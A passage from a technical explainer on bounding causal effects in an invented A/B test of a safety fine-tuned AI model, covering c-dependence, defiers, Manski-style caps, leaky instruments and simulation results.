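Limiting how much user traits such as age or country affect assignment is enough to satisfy the definition, even though it is stated in terms of harm. Suppose no combination of hidden traits moves a user's chance of getting the tuned model by more than c, and assignment has no other link with harm. The turns that would go wrong come from a mixture of these users, so their average chance of getting the tuned model can't be off by more than c either. The definition can still hold when a trait shifts assignment by more than c, if that trait predicts harm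 only weakly.

If the developer has recorded traits such as country and plan, the same condition can apply within each group of users who share those traits, and the developer averages the groups' bounds as before. A believable value of c depends on how the product assigns its models.

### From an arm's harm rate to everyone's

The tuned arm of the invented test had 50 harmful turns among its 100,000 users. To find the effect of assignment, we also need to know how many of the 100,000 users in the old arm would have had a harmful turn if assigned the tuned model.

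Suppose turns that would go wrong under the tuned assignment had a 45% chance of landing in the tuned arm. The 50 we saw are then 45% of all such turns, so there are about 111 among the 200,000 users, or 55.6 per 100,000. If the chance was 55%, there are about 91, or 45.5 per 100,000.

This is Bayes' rule. Let r be an arm's observed harm rate and p its share of all users. Then

P(Y(D(z)) = 1) = p·r / P(Z = z | Y(D(z)) = 1).

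Under c-dependence, the denominator lies between p − c and p + c, which gives

r · p/(p + c) ≤ P(Y(D(z)) = 1) ≤ r · p/(p − c).

The lower bound is the arm's rate times p/(p + c), and the upper bound is that rate times p/(p − c). With two equal arms and c = 0.05, the factors are 0.91 and 1.11.

The full formulas have more terms because c also limits how far assignment may depend on the absence of harm. For example, Picchetti includes the upper bound (p·r + c)/(p + c), which can be tighter than r·p/(p − c) when harm is common. In the old arm of the invented test, the first bound equals about 9,200 per 100,000 and the second equals 133, so the first has no effect. The simple factor gives the tighter upper bound as long as c is below p(1 − 2r), which is just under 0.5 here.

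### The effect of assignment

At c = 0.05, the harm rate would be between 45.5 and 55.6 per 100,000 if everyone were assigned the tuned model, and between 109.1 and 133.3 if everyone were assigned the old model. The effect of assignment is the first rate minus the second, so it lies between 45.5 − 133.3 ≈ −88 and 55.6 − 109.1 ≈ −54 per 100,000.

This interval is sharp because the data fix only each arm's harm rate under the model it received. We can set the rate each arm would have had under the other model separately, each at its limit. The upper end requires harm-prone users to be scarce in the tuned arm, whether we define harm-prone by outcomes under the tuned or the untuned model, and the data don't rule this out.

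Some developers will know the direction of the selection. Suppose harm-prone users were at least as likely as others to be in the tuned arm, perhaps because the developer gave it first to accounts with earlier safety flags. Then, as estimates for all users, the tuned arm's rate of 50 per 100,000 is too high and the old arm's 120 is too low. Assignment to the tuned arm therefore reduces the rate by at least 70 per 100,000, however strong the selection. The rest of this section assumes that the developer doesn't know the direction.

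### The complier effect

If there are no defiers and assignment affects harm only through the served model, the complier effect is still the effect of assignment divided by the share of compliers. But that share is no longer exactly 93%, because assignment may also depend on which model would serve a turn.

Picchetti bounds the share the same way as harm. At c = 0.05, the tuned model would serve between 94.4% and 95.5% of turns if everyone were assigned to it, and between 1.8% and 2.2% if everyone were assigned to the old model. The kind of bound used for harmless turns matters here because the tuned model serves most turns in the tuned arm. Compliers therefore make up between 92.2% and 93.6% of turns, and the complier effect lies between −87.9/0.922 = −95 and −53.5/0.936 = −57 per 100,000.

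The published ratio formula divides the lower bound on the effect of assignment by the largest complier share, and the upper bound by the smallest. This is correct when the whole interval is positive. When the effect is negative, dividing by the largest share puts the lower bound too close to zero, so the formula gives an interval that is too narrow, here −94 to −58.

An error of one harmful turn per 100,000 hardly matters, but the error grows with noncompliance. If the tuned model had answered only 30% of the turns in its own arm, with the harm totals in both arms unchanged, the correct interval would be −351 to −170 per 100,000, but the printed formula would give −279 to −214. The developer can easily fix this by counting harmless replies instead of harmful ones, which makes the effect positive, and flipping the sign at the end. Another easy fix is to divide each end by whichever share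 makes the interval wider, which also works when the interval includes zero.

The complier interval is valid, but Picchetti notes that it isn't sharp when one limit applies to harm and another to the served model. The most extreme effect of assignment and the most extreme complier share may not be possible together. He therefore considers *joint c-dependence*, which limits the chance of assignment given both the grade and the served model. His 2025 formula replaces c with 2c in some places and gives a wider interval, −104 to −56 after the sign correction. This wider interval is unnecessary because the separate bounds still apply. If the chance of assignment is within c for every combination of grade and served model, it is also within c on average over the grades.

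In a later paper, *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence*, Picchetti (2026) drops the 2c terms and adds up bounds for each combination. In the invented test, this again gives −95 to −57. He shows that the complier interval is sharp when c = 0 and the defier share is within certain limits, but that it is not sharp in general when c is above zero.

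### The population effect

Even with random assignment, noncompliance makes the population effect hard to determine. Letting assignment depend on user traits adds comparatively little difficulty.

The tuned model's harm rate over all turns is at least the rate of harmful turns it produced in its own arm, adjusted downwards (38 × 0.91 = 35 per 100,000). It is at most that unadjusted rate plus the rate of turns in the arm that it didn't answer, adjusted upwards (5,038 × 1.11 = 5,598). The old model's rate lies between 110 × 0.91 = 100 and 2,110 × 1.11 = 2,344. The difference, tuned minus old, therefore lies between −2,310 and +5,498. The formula in Picchetti's 2026 paper gives −2,325 to +5,511, which is slightly wider because it counts some always-takers' harmful turns twice.

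In *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) prove that bounds of this type are sharp when c limits the dependence between assignment and each potential grade, Y(1) and Y(0). Their result allows any number of defiers. They also show that a direct effect of assignment on harm is mathematically equivalent to dependence between assignment and harm, so one value of c can represent either problem if the other is absent.

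| c (invented data, per 100,000) | Effect of assignment | Complier effect | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | −75 | −2,072 to +4,928 |
| 0.05 | −88 to −54 | −95 to −57 | −2,310 to +5,498 |
| 0.10 | −108 to −38 | −119 to −40 | −2,606 to +6,206 |
| 0.20 | −164 to −2 | −186 to −3 | −3,490 to +8,318 |
| 0.25 | −207 to +20 | −240 to +23 | −4,195 to +10,003 |

To learn the sign of the population effect, the developer still has to bound how far routing depends on hidden risk. Λ was that bound for a randomized test, and it can be combined with c. With Λ = 20, the interval is −117 to −32 per 100,000 under random assignment and widens to −136 to −13 when c = 0.05. At that value of c, the conclusion that the fine-tune reduces harm across all turns holds up to about Λ = 26, compared with 36 under random assignment.

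The combination also helps interpret a contradiction from the randomized case. With Λ = 3, the two arms of the invented test limited the tuned model's harm rate to at most 44 and at least 173 per 100,000. A developer might blame failed randomization. The rate under the tuned model would then have to be 3.9 times as high among users in the old arm as among users in the tuned arm, which requires a c of at least 0.30. Diegert and colleagues call the smallest departure that reconciles the data with the assumptions the *falsification point*. Here it is large enough to put even the sign of the effect of assignment in doubt, so a developer who blamed the randomization would also have to give up the main result.

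### How much selection would undo the result

The breakdown value is the largest c at which the conclusion still holds. For the conclusion that assignment to the tuned model reduces harm, it is the c at which the upper end of the interval reaches zero:

50 × 0.5/(0.5 − c) = 120 × 0.5/(0.5 + c).

The solution is c = 35/170, or about 0.206. The complier effect has the same breakdown value, because without defiers it always has the same sign as the effect of assignment.

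At the breakdown value, harm-prone turns had a 29.4% chance of being in the tuned arm, compared with 50% for turns in general. The earlier example of two equally safe models, with risky users making up 3% of the tuned arm and 10% of the old arm, has exactly this value, since 50/170 is 29.4%. The risky users had only a 23% chance of being in the tuned arm. Selection on the trait has to be stronger than selection on harm because some harmful turns came from ordinary users.

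A breakdown value of 0.206 is less reassuring than it sounds, because harm is so rare that the value concerns very few people. If the models were equally safe, a fair split of the 170 harmful turns would put 85 in each arm. Moving 35 of them from the tuned arm to the old one is enough to produce the observed difference. But an assignment rule can't identify in advance the 35 people who will receive a harmful reply. It has to use a trait that predicts harm imperfectly, so it must misplace many more people. In the example with risky users, it moved about 3,500 of 13,000.

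**The result in odds.** The breakdown value becomes simpler, and more general, if we express the dependence in odds. Let p now be the share of users assigned the tuned model, r₁ the tuned arm's harm rate and r₀ the old arm's. By Bayes' rule, for either assignment z,

P(Y(D(z)) = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y(D(z)) = 1 | Z = 0) = odds(Z = 1 | Y(D(z)) = 1) / odds(Z = 1).

Diegert and colleagues use the same rearrangement to turn a limit on odds into a limit on the ratio of harm rates in the two arms. Suppose harm-prone users' odds of being assigned the tuned model are lower than average by a factor g. The equation then gives us both of the unseen rates:

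- Users in the old arm would have had a harm rate of g·r₁ under the tuned assignment.
- Users in the tuned arm would have had a harm rate of r₀/g under the old assignment.

Averaging over the two arms gives the rates if everyone had the same assignment:

- everyone assigned the tuned model: p·r₁ + (1 − p)·g·r₁ = r₁ · [p + (1 − p)g]
- everyone assigned the old model: (1 − p)·r₀ + p·r₀/g = (r₀/g) · [p + (1 − p)g]

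The effect of assignment is the difference:

(r₁ − r₀/g) · [p + (1 − p)g].

The expression in square brackets is positive, so the sign depends only on r₁ − r₀/g. The effect is negative as long as g is smaller than r₀/r₁. Of all forms of selection within the factor g, the case above is the least favourable to the tuned model, so no weaker selection can reverse the sign.

In the invented test, r₀/r₁ = 120/50 = 2.4. The conclusion holds unless harm-prone users' odds of being assigned the tuned model are at least 2.4 times lower than average. A developer can calculate this figure from the two harm rates without knowing how many users were in each arm.

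The proof depends little on harm being rare. If harm-prone users are under-represented in the tuned arm, harmless users must be slightly over-represented there, and if harm were common, this second imbalance could exceed the limit before the first does. At the breakdown point, this can happen only if the two arms' harm rates add up to more than 100%.

Accounting for sampling error lowers both the ratio and c. With only 50 and 120 events, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the ratio is about 1.8, which corresponds to c = 0.145 with equal arms. A cautious developer would report these values instead of 2.4 and 0.206. Picchetti likewise recommends one-sided intervals for breakdown values, because overstating robustness is worse than understating it.

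### Why c misleads in small rollouts

Developers often give a new model to a small share of users first. Suppose the arms had the same harm rates as in the invented table, 50 and 120 per 100,000, but only 5% of users had been assigned the tuned model. For any split, the breakdown value is

c = p(1 − p)(r₀ − r₁) / [p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀].

| Share assigned the tuned model (invented) | Breakdown c | Chance of the tuned model for harm-prone users at breakdown | Odds factor |
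|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.206 | 29.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.106 | 9.4% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.029 | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.4% | 2.4 |

Selection of the same relative strength overturns both the result from the 5% rollout and the one from the even split. The rollout result looks seven times as fragile when judged by c because c measures selection in percentage points. Lowering a harm-prone user's chance of being assigned to the tuned arm from 50% to 47% creates a slight imbalance, but lowering it from 5% to 2% removes more than half of the harm-prone users who would otherwise have been in that arm.

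A fixed c is also misleading in the other direction, for the same reason. With an even split, c = 0.05 gave an effect of assignment between −88 and −54 per 100,000. In a 5% rollout, the same c lets harm-prone users' chance of being assigned to the tuned arm fall almost to zero, so we can no longer learn from that arm how they would fare. The interval widens to between −102 and about +49,900 per 100,000.

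A numerical example in Masten and Poirier, with a continuous outcome and one recorded yes-or-no trait, shows how much the assignment probabilities matter. When 60% of people with the trait and 40% of the others take the treatment, the conclusion that the average effect is positive holds for c up to about 0.26. When the shares are 90% and 10%, with the outcomes in each group unchanged, it holds only up to about 0.085. A developer who tunes the rollout separately for each country or plan faces the same issue, because the same c will be far more permissive in groups where almost everyone has the same model.

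A developer who uses c should therefore also report the share of users assigned the tuned model, or convert c to an odds factor. In a 5% rollout, a c of 0.01 means that harm-prone users' chance of being assigned the tuned model could be 4% instead of 5%, an odds factor of about 1.3. With an even split, the same odds factor corresponds to a c of about 0.06.

### Adding defiers

The complier effect also depends on there being no defiers. A test may have both defiers and assignment that depends on user traits, for instance if users choose their own test group and then switch models in a menu.

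Noack (2021), in *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption*, starts from a formula for the ratio estimate. Multiplying it by its denominator gives, under random assignment,

effect of assignment = (complier share × complier effect) − (defier share × defier effect).

Defiers enter the formula with a minus sign because they get the old model when assigned to the tuned one. The left-hand side is the effect of assignment on all turns, including defiers, and random assignment is enough to measure it. Defiers are a problem only when we try to attribute the difference to compliers, so a developer who will launch with the same routing can ignore them.

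Picchetti's 2026 paper gives bounds for the "ITT", which usually means the effect of assignment, but its proof defines the ITT as the complier effect times the complier share. The two quantities are equal only when there are no defiers or the model makes no difference to them on average. The term that widens the paper's bounds by the share of defiers therefore applies only to the result for compliers, not to the effect of assignment.

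**The frontier.** Picchetti plots the combinations of c and defier share at which a conclusion just survives, which he calls a *breakdown frontier*. More of one violation leaves room for less of the other. Each defier turn can change the compliers' total by at most one harmful turn, so for the invented test the frontier is

defier share = 120 × 0.5/(0.5 + c) − 50 × 0.5/(0.5 − c), per 100,000 turns.

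This allows 70 defiers per 100,000 turns at c = 0, 54 at c = 0.05, 38 at c = 0.10 and none at c = 0.206. It seems, then, that a defier share of 0.07% could overturn the conclusion about compliers even if assignment were perfectly random. This would happen if each of the 70 defier turns were harmful with the tuned model and harmless with the old one. The old arm would send these turns to the tuned model, and the resulting harm would account for the whole difference between the arms.

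The invented data rule out this scenario. If 70 defier turns had been harmful with the tuned model in the old arm, that cell of the table would show at least 70 harmful turns, but it shows 10. The frontier is valid, in that the conclusion holds everywhere inside it, but it isn't sharp here. The worst case in Picchetti's proof of sharpness requires that there be no more defiers than harmful turns in that cell, here at most 0.01%.

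Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, derives sharp bounds on the complier effect for any given share of defiers. One term in those bounds is enough for the invented case, and we can obtain it by counting. Compliers had at most 38 harmful turns per 100,000 with the tuned model, the total for that model in its own arm. With the old model, they had at least 110 − 12 = 98, because never-takers can account for at most the 12 harmful turns that the old model produced in the tuned arm. The tuned model therefore averted at least 60 harmful turns per 100,000 among compliers, however many defiers there were. Dividing 60 by the largest possible complier share, 95%, gives a reduction of 63, which agrees with the bounds of −88 to −63 on the complier effect that Tian and colleagues' method gave for the same table.

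With a different table, a defier share of 0.07% would be enough to allow a complier effect of zero. Suppose the safety rule had sent so many dangerous messages to the tuned model that the tuned model produced 80 of the old arm's 120 harmful turns and the old model only 40. Defiers could then account for 70 of the 80, and the remaining turns would be consistent with 28 harmful turns among compliers under either model. Before worrying about defiers, the developer should check the harmful turns in the two noncompliant cells, because defiers can have little effect on the estimate if those cells contain few.

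The counting argument extends to assignment that depends on traits if we use joint c-dependence and adjust each cell by the factors p/(p + c) and p/(p − c). The change in harmful turns among compliers per 100,000 turns is then at most 50 × 0.5/(0.5 − c) − 110 × 0.5/(0.5 + c). This bound is negative when c is below 0.1875, so no number of defiers can reverse the sign in that range. Allowing for defiers lowers the threshold only from 0.206 to 0.1875, which is much better than we would expect from the frontier.

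Noack's own approach limits how different defiers can be from compliers. If the effects in the two groups differ by at most d, the complier effect lies within d × (defier share)/0.93 of the ratio estimate of −75 per 100,000. With 1% defiers, the effects would have to differ by 7,000 per 100,000 before the sign could change, which is fourteen times the highest harm rate in the invented table. This method suits a developer who has some idea of how the fine-tune affects people who switch models, while Duarte's needs only the counts.

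Direct effects of assignment are a more serious threat here than defiers. Duarte also bounds the complier effect when assignment itself may change the grade on a limited share of turns, even when the same model answers. In the invented test, the bounds no longer determine the effect's sign once that share reaches 0.07%. The output filter described earlier could produce a share that large, and the counts in the table don't rule it out.

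## Theory: other ways to state how far assignment is from random

To use c or the odds factor, a developer has to judge how strongly a user's chance of getting the tuned model depended on risk. Some developers can better judge something else, such as how much the users in the two arms differ, which arm has the riskier users, or what else changed along with the model. They can use other measures to turn this knowledge into bounds.

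### A cap on the gap between the arms

If everyone had the same assignment, the two arms' harm rates would differ only because their users differ. In 2003, the economist Charles Manski proposed a limit, K, on this gap. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, derive the bounds that follow. For both assignments (z = 0 or 1), the assumption is

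|P(Y(D(z)) = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y(D(z)) = 1 | Z = 0)| ≤ K.

Suppose K is 20 per 100,000 in the invented test. The tuned arm had 50 harmful turns per 100,000, so the old arm would have had between 30 and 70 if it had been assigned the tuned model. Averaging the two arms gives 40 to 60 if everyone were assigned the tuned model, and the same steps give 110 to 130 if everyone were assigned the old one. The effect of assignment is therefore between −90 and −50, which is the raw difference plus or minus K.

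This rule applies to any split between the arms, unless K is so large that a harm rate would have to fall below zero or rise above 100%. K therefore avoids the problem that c has with small rollouts. The conclusion that the fine-tune reduces harm holds until K reaches 70. At that point, the old arm would have had 120 harmful turns per 100,000 under either assignment, and the tuned arm would have had 50. An odds factor of 2.4 implies the same rates.

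The drawback of K is that its meaning depends on how common harm is. In the invented test, with K = 50, the old arm's rate under the tuned assignment could be anything from zero to double the tuned arm's rate. In a product with 5,000 harmful turns per 100,000, the same K would allow a difference of only 1% of that rate.

### Choosing K when the lottery is known

Kline and Masten mainly study randomized experiments. Even a fair lottery can put the riskier people in one arm, so in a finite group random assignment doesn't strictly rule out any value of the effect. It only makes large gaps unlikely. They use this to choose K:

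1. Fill in the unseen outcomes in one possible way.
2. Calculate how often the lottery would keep the gap within K under both assignments.
3. Find the way of filling in the outcomes that makes this probability lowest.
4. Choose the smallest K for which even the lowest probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%.

One of their examples is a study of ten day care centres, six of which fined parents for late pick-ups. The centres with fines had 13 more late parents a week than the others. At K = 18.9, which meets the 90% level, the effect is between −6 and +22. The conclusion that fines didn't reduce lateness holds up to K = 12.9, and the lottery had at least a 65% chance of keeping the gap within 12.9.

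The method works poorly for rare harm unless the developer adds an assumption. In the invented test, the method allows every unseen grade to be harmful. About half of all users would then have a harmful turn under each assignment, and fully random assignment would produce a gap above 438 per 100,000 one time in twenty. K would have to be at least 438 per 100,000, six times the observed difference.

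Kline and Masten suggest limiting the variance of the outcomes as one remedy. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, this means limiting its rate. If neither assignment would cause more than 200 harmful turns per 100,000 across all users, a K of about 45 reaches the 95% level, and the effect lies between −115 and −25. The ordinary margin of error is narrower, at ±26, because it uses the observed harm rates to estimate the unseen ones.

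They also show that recorded traits can help if the analyst assumes these traits explain at least a certain share of the variation in outcomes. In an experiment on management practices at 17 textile firms, the lottery had at least a 20% chance of producing enough balance to support a positive effect. This lower bound rises to about 45% if earlier management scores explain at least 40% of the variation. A developer could not make a similar assumption about rare harm. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, risky users had 51 times the harm rate of other users, yet knowing which users were risky would explain only 0.7% of the variation.

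All of this requires knowing the probability of every possible allocation of users to arms. *Natural Experiments* (2020) defines a natural experiment as one in which nobody knows these probabilities. They are also unknown in a test that users opt into, and a developer who assumes a coin toss assigned those users will choose a K that is too small. Having a hundred times as many users would reduce the K of 45 to 4.5, but it would not reduce a gap caused by self-selection.

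Kline and Masten bound the complier effect only for tests in which the old arm never gets the tuned model. Their interval is the ratio estimate plus or minus K divided by the complier share, and K needs to limit only the gap in harm under the old model. If the tuned model answered 95% of turns in its own arm, K = 20 would move the estimate by at most 21 per 100,000. The result applies to compliers in the tuned arm. It doesn't cover the invented test, because the tuned model also answered 2% of turns in that test's old arm.

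### A known direction

A developer may know which arm has the riskier users without knowing how much riskier they are. Manski and the economist John Pepper introduced the term *monotone instrumental variable* for this kind of instrument, where average potential outcomes never fall as the instrument increases.

The earlier example of a developer who gives the tuned model first to accounts with safety flags fits this description. In that example, assignment to the tuned model reduces harm by at least 70 per 100,000. The assumption puts almost no limit on how large the reduction could be. Everyone in the tuned arm might have had a harmful turn if assigned the old model, which would make the reduction about 50,000 per 100,000. But a developer who wants to know whether the fine-tune helps needs only the lower bound.

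For that purpose, knowing the direction can be as good as randomization, even with noncompliance. The tuned model's harm rate over all turns in the tuned arm would be at most 5,038 per 100,000, and its rate in the old arm can't be higher because that arm is less risky. The old model's rate in the old arm would be at least 110, and its rate in the riskier tuned arm can't be lower. The population effect is therefore at most 5,038 − 110 = +4,928 per 100,000, the same upper bound as under random assignment. Adding the limit Λ on how far routing depends on hidden risk lowers this bound as before, and the conclusion that the fine-tune reduces harm again holds up to about Λ = 36.

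The direction has to hold under both models. Flagged accounts are probably riskier than others with the old model, but they could be safer than others with the tuned model if the developer trained it on prompts from those accounts.

If cautious users opted into the tuned arm instead, the bias would have the opposite sign. The developer would learn only that assignment reduces harm by no more than 70, and it might increase harm. Adding a cap of K = 20 would again give a useful interval, with the effect between −70 and −50.

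### The covariance between assignment and harm

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments*, let each user have a different, unknown chance π of assignment to the tuned arm. They show that the expected raw difference equals the average effect on users in the tuned arm plus a bias:

bias = Cov(π, Y(D(0))) / [p(1 − p)].

Here p is the tuned arm's share of users, and Y(D(0)) is the grade a turn would get under the old assignment. When the arms are the same size, the bias is four times the covariance. A covariance of −17.5 would therefore explain the whole difference of −70 per 100,000 in the invented test.

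For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is the harm rate times the difference between harm-prone users' average chance of assignment and that of all users. If the models were equally safe, the overall harm rate would be 85 per 100,000. The selection needed would be the same as at the breakdown value of c, so the covariance would be 85 × (−0.206) = −17.5 per 100,000.

Using the covariance requires less knowledge than using K, because it involves harm only under the old assignment, but it gives the effect only for users in the tuned arm. Like c, it also depends on the split. In a 5% rollout with the same harm rates, a covariance of −3.3 would be enough to explain the difference.

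Converting the covariance to a correlation makes dangerous selection look harmless. In the example of two equally safe models, the correlation between a user's chance of assignment and harm is only −0.085, yet it accounts for the entire apparent benefit. The correlation is small because most harm remains unpredictable even when we know who the risky users are.

Harm rates from before the test can remove part of the bias. Suppose that in the month before the invented test, when everyone had the old model, users later assigned to the tuned model had 100 harmful turns per 100,000 and those later assigned to the old model had 115. Subtracting this earlier gap of −15 from the raw difference gives −55. Rambachan and Roth show that the remaining bias depends on the covariance between assignment and the *change* in harm. Lasting differences in risk between users therefore don't bias the estimate,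 but it is still biased if harm rates in the two arms would have changed differently without the new model.

Their result for compliers depends on two covariances, one with harm under the old assignment and one with being an always-taker. If both are zero and there are no defiers, the ratio estimate is a weighted average of the effects on compliers, with more weight on those more likely to be in the tuned arm. Suppose that in the invented test the first covariance is within 5 per 100,000 of zero and the second is within 0.005 of zero. Then the effect of assignment attributable to compliers is between −90 and −50 per 100,000, and the weighted share of compliers is between 91% and 95%. The effect on compliers is therefore between −99 and −53 per 100,000.

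### Limits on hidden traits

Ramsahai (2012), in *Causal Bounds and Observable Constraints for Non-deterministic Models*, calculates bounds on the effect when the analyst drops the assumption of randomization without replacing it. His example is a doctor who knows the patients' health and lets it influence who gets which treatment. The resulting interval always includes zero, and no data could contradict the model. For the vitamin A trial, the bounds on the population effect widen to between −41,300 and +58,700 deaths per 100,000. For the invented test, they widen back to −48,537 to +51,463, the interval calculated without using assignment.

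Silva and Evans (2014), in *Causal Inference through a Witness Protection Program*, allow intermediate cases. They designed their method for observational data, where an algorithm searches the recorded traits for one that can serve as an instrument. If U stands for all the hidden traits that influence both the served model and harm, they assume that

β₁ · P(U) ≤ P(U | Z = z) ≤ β₂ · P(U).

The bounds β₁ and β₂ limit how far the mix of users in each arm may differ from the overall mix. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 1.1, a kind of user that makes up 10% of all users must make up between 9% and 11% of each arm. In the invented test, these limits adjust each arm's harm rate by the same factors as c = 0.05 with equal arms, so the effect of assignment is again between −88 and −54 per 100,000.

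People may find the mix of users easier to think about than chances of assignment, but the limit has to hold for every kind of user. In the example of equally safe models, risky users are 6.5% of the total but only 3% of the tuned arm, so β₁ can be at most 0.46.

Silva and Evans also limit how much hidden traits may change the harm rate, which helps bound the population effect. Suppose assignment is random, and no kind of user has a harm rate more than ε above or below the observed rate for the same arm and served model. The tuned model's rate over all turns is then at most 38 + 0.05 × (40 + ε) per 100,000, which is below the old model's minimum of 110 if ε is less than 1,400. However, a few people skilled at defeating safeguards might get a harmful reply one time in ten, a rate of 10,000 per 100,000. They would violate the limit even if they were too rare to affect the average.

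One way they suggest choosing the limits is to decide how wide an interval would still be useful, then search for limits that produce that width. In their experiments, two very different sets of assumptions both gave intervals about 30 percentage points wide. One set allowed hidden traits to have large effects but no dependence between those traits and the instrument, while the other allowed smaller effects and some dependence. A developer making a safety decision should not choose limits this way, because a useful width is no evidence that the assumptions are true.

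The data can sometimes refute a set of assumptions by violating a constraint that those assumptions imply. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) extends an earlier method for instrumental variables to a wider class of models with categorical data, and proves that the extended method finds every such constraint on the observed data.

### When something else ships with the model

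A developer can randomize perfectly and still fail to isolate the effect of the fine-tune. An output filter that ships with the tuned model violates the exclusion restriction, as we saw, and so does a new system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation). This violation matters when the developer wants to know the effect of the fine-tune itself, perhaps to decide whether to use it in another product. If the developer will launch the whole package together, the effect of assignment is still the right quantity to estimate.

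Picchetti notes that most work on imperfect instruments concerns such direct effects rather than non-random assignment. Watson, Penn and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments*, study instruments that may affect the outcome directly, but only up to a limit τ (tau). With one instrument and the variables measured from their averages, their model is

D = βZ + error, Y = γZ + θD + error, |γ| ≤ τ.

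Here θ is the effect of the served model and γ is the direct effect of assignment. The raw difference is γ + βθ, so θ = (raw difference − γ)/β.

Suppose the direct effect in the invented test is at most 20 per 100,000 in either direction. If a new filter averted 20 harmful turns, only 50 of the 70 fewer harmful turns are due to the model. If a new system prompt caused 20 extra harmful turns, the model must have averted 90. Dividing by the complier share of 0.93 gives

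−90/0.93 ≈ −97 and −50/0.93 ≈ −54.

The complier estimate of −75 thus becomes an interval of −97 to −54.

Watson and colleagues prove their bounds only for linear models, in which the effect of the served model is the same with or without the filter. A real filter is unlikely to work this way. Suppose the filter blocks half of all harmful replies, whichever model writes them. Without the filter, the tuned arm would have had 100 harmful turns per 100,000 instead of 50, making the difference from the old arm −20 and the complier effect −22. With the filter in both arms, the old arm would have had 60 harmful turns per 100,000, making the difference −10 and the complier effect −11. The fine-tune thus averts twice as much harm without the filter as with it.

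The hand calculation doesn't need linearity if the developer defines the direct effect as the average change from adding the filter to the tuned arm, with each turn's served model held fixed. The result is then the complier effect *without* the filter. In the example, the direct effect is −50, and (−70 + 50)/0.93 again gives −22.

Choosing τ is hard because a value that is too small still gives an interval, but that interval may not contain the true effect. Data from several instruments may show that some direct effect must exist, but a lone A/B test can't show this because the linear model can always fit a single instrument with no direct effect. A better solution is to add a third arm that combines the old model with the new prompt or filter. Comparing this arm with the tuned arm holds the prompt or filter fixed, so the developer doesn't have to guess its direct effect.

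Ramsahai's version of the limit doesn't require a linear model. He assumes that assignment changes the chance of the outcome by at most ε for any kind of person and either treatment. He calculates bounds only for ε = 0.5, or 50,000 per 100,000, which is far too loose for rare harm. In the vitamin A trial, that value widens the interval to between −21,200 and +39,200 deaths per 100,000. In a trial of a cholesterol treatment, it widens the interval from between +39 and +78 percentage points to between +5 and +86, so the effect is still positive. Silva and Evans later gave formulas for any ε, but these don't always produce the narrowest possible interval.

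The following table matches each measure to the knowledge it requires. All effects refer to the invented test.

| What the developer can judge | Suitable measure | Result (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| How much assignment favoured or avoided harm-prone users | c or the odds factor | Assignment reduces harm up to c = 0.206, or a factor of 2.4 |
| How different the arms' harm rates would be under the same assignment | K | Effect of assignment is −70 ± K; negative up to K = 70 |
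| The exact lottery, and a ceiling on harm | K chosen by Kline and Masten's method | −115 to −25 with a ceiling of 200 |
| Only that the tuned arm has the riskier users | Monotone instrumental variable | Assignment reduces harm by at least 70 |
| How assignment chances vary with harm under the old assignment | Rambachan and Roth's covariance | A covariance of −17.5 would explain the whole difference |
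| How different the mix of users is in each arm | Silva and Evans's ratio limits | −88 to −54 with limits of 0.9 and 1.1 |
| How much a new prompt or filter could change harm by itself | Limit τ on the direct effect | Complier effect is −97 to −54 with τ = 20 |

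## Simulations and re-analyses: how the bounds behave on data

Most of the intervals so far treat the harm rates as exact, but rates estimated from samples have error. Re-analyses of real studies show how far assignment can depart from random before a published finding no longer holds.

### An example with a known answer

Picchetti's 2026 paper begins with constructed data. Of every 1,000 people, 600 are assigned to a treatment and 400 are not. In the assigned group, 75% take the treatment and 50% have the outcome. In the other group, both figures are 25%. The effect of assignment is therefore 25 percentage points. Half the people are compliers, so the effect among compliers is 25/0.5 = 50 percentage points.

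Without defiers, the lower bound on the complier effect stays positive up to c = 0.15. With 10% defiers, it stays positive up to about c = 0.10. If assignment is independent (c = 0), Picchetti's frontier allows up to 25% defiers while the effect remains positive. The stronger conclusion that the effect is at least half its true value holds only up to c = 0.075 without defiers, or up to 10% defiers at c = 0.

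In terms of odds, this result is slightly more fragile than the one in the invented A/B test, even though its effect is more than 300 times larger. The two groups' outcome rates differ by a factor of 2 here, compared with 2.4 in the invented test.

The limits on defiers are too cautious here, as they were for the invented table. In the assigned group, 33.3% of people took the treatment and had the outcome. Always-takers account for at most 12.5 points of that, because the same share was only 12.5% in the other group. Compliers who have the outcome when treated therefore make up at least 20.8% of everyone, while compliers who have it when untreated make up at most 12.5%. The complier effect is positive however many defiers there are, and it stays positive up to c = 0.067 when each cell is adjusted for c.

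### Estimates from repeated samples

A Monte Carlo simulation draws many artificial samples from a population whose true values the researcher has set. Bias is the average error of the estimates. Coverage is the share of samples in which the confidence interval contains the truth, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

| Simulation (yes-or-no outcomes) | Sample size | Samples drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
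| Picchetti, 2025 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Bias in breakdown values of at most 0.011; coverage of 91.6% to 95.4% |
| Picchetti, 2026 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 500 at each size | Very little bias at 1,000; estimates closer to the truth at 2,000 |
| Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen | 6,000 | 500 per setting | Coverage of 95.0% to 97.6% for the whole interval and 89.6% to 95.0% for either end alone |

In the 2025 simulations, eight of the nine coverage rates fell below 95%. The intervals are one-sided lower limits on a breakdown value, so a miss means the researcher has overstated how robust a finding is. In the worst case, this happened in 8.4% of samples instead of the intended 5%. The 2026 simulations use the constructed example above and plot the average confidence limit. The plot shows that the estimates are centred correctly, but without coverage rates readers cannot tell how often the limit holds.

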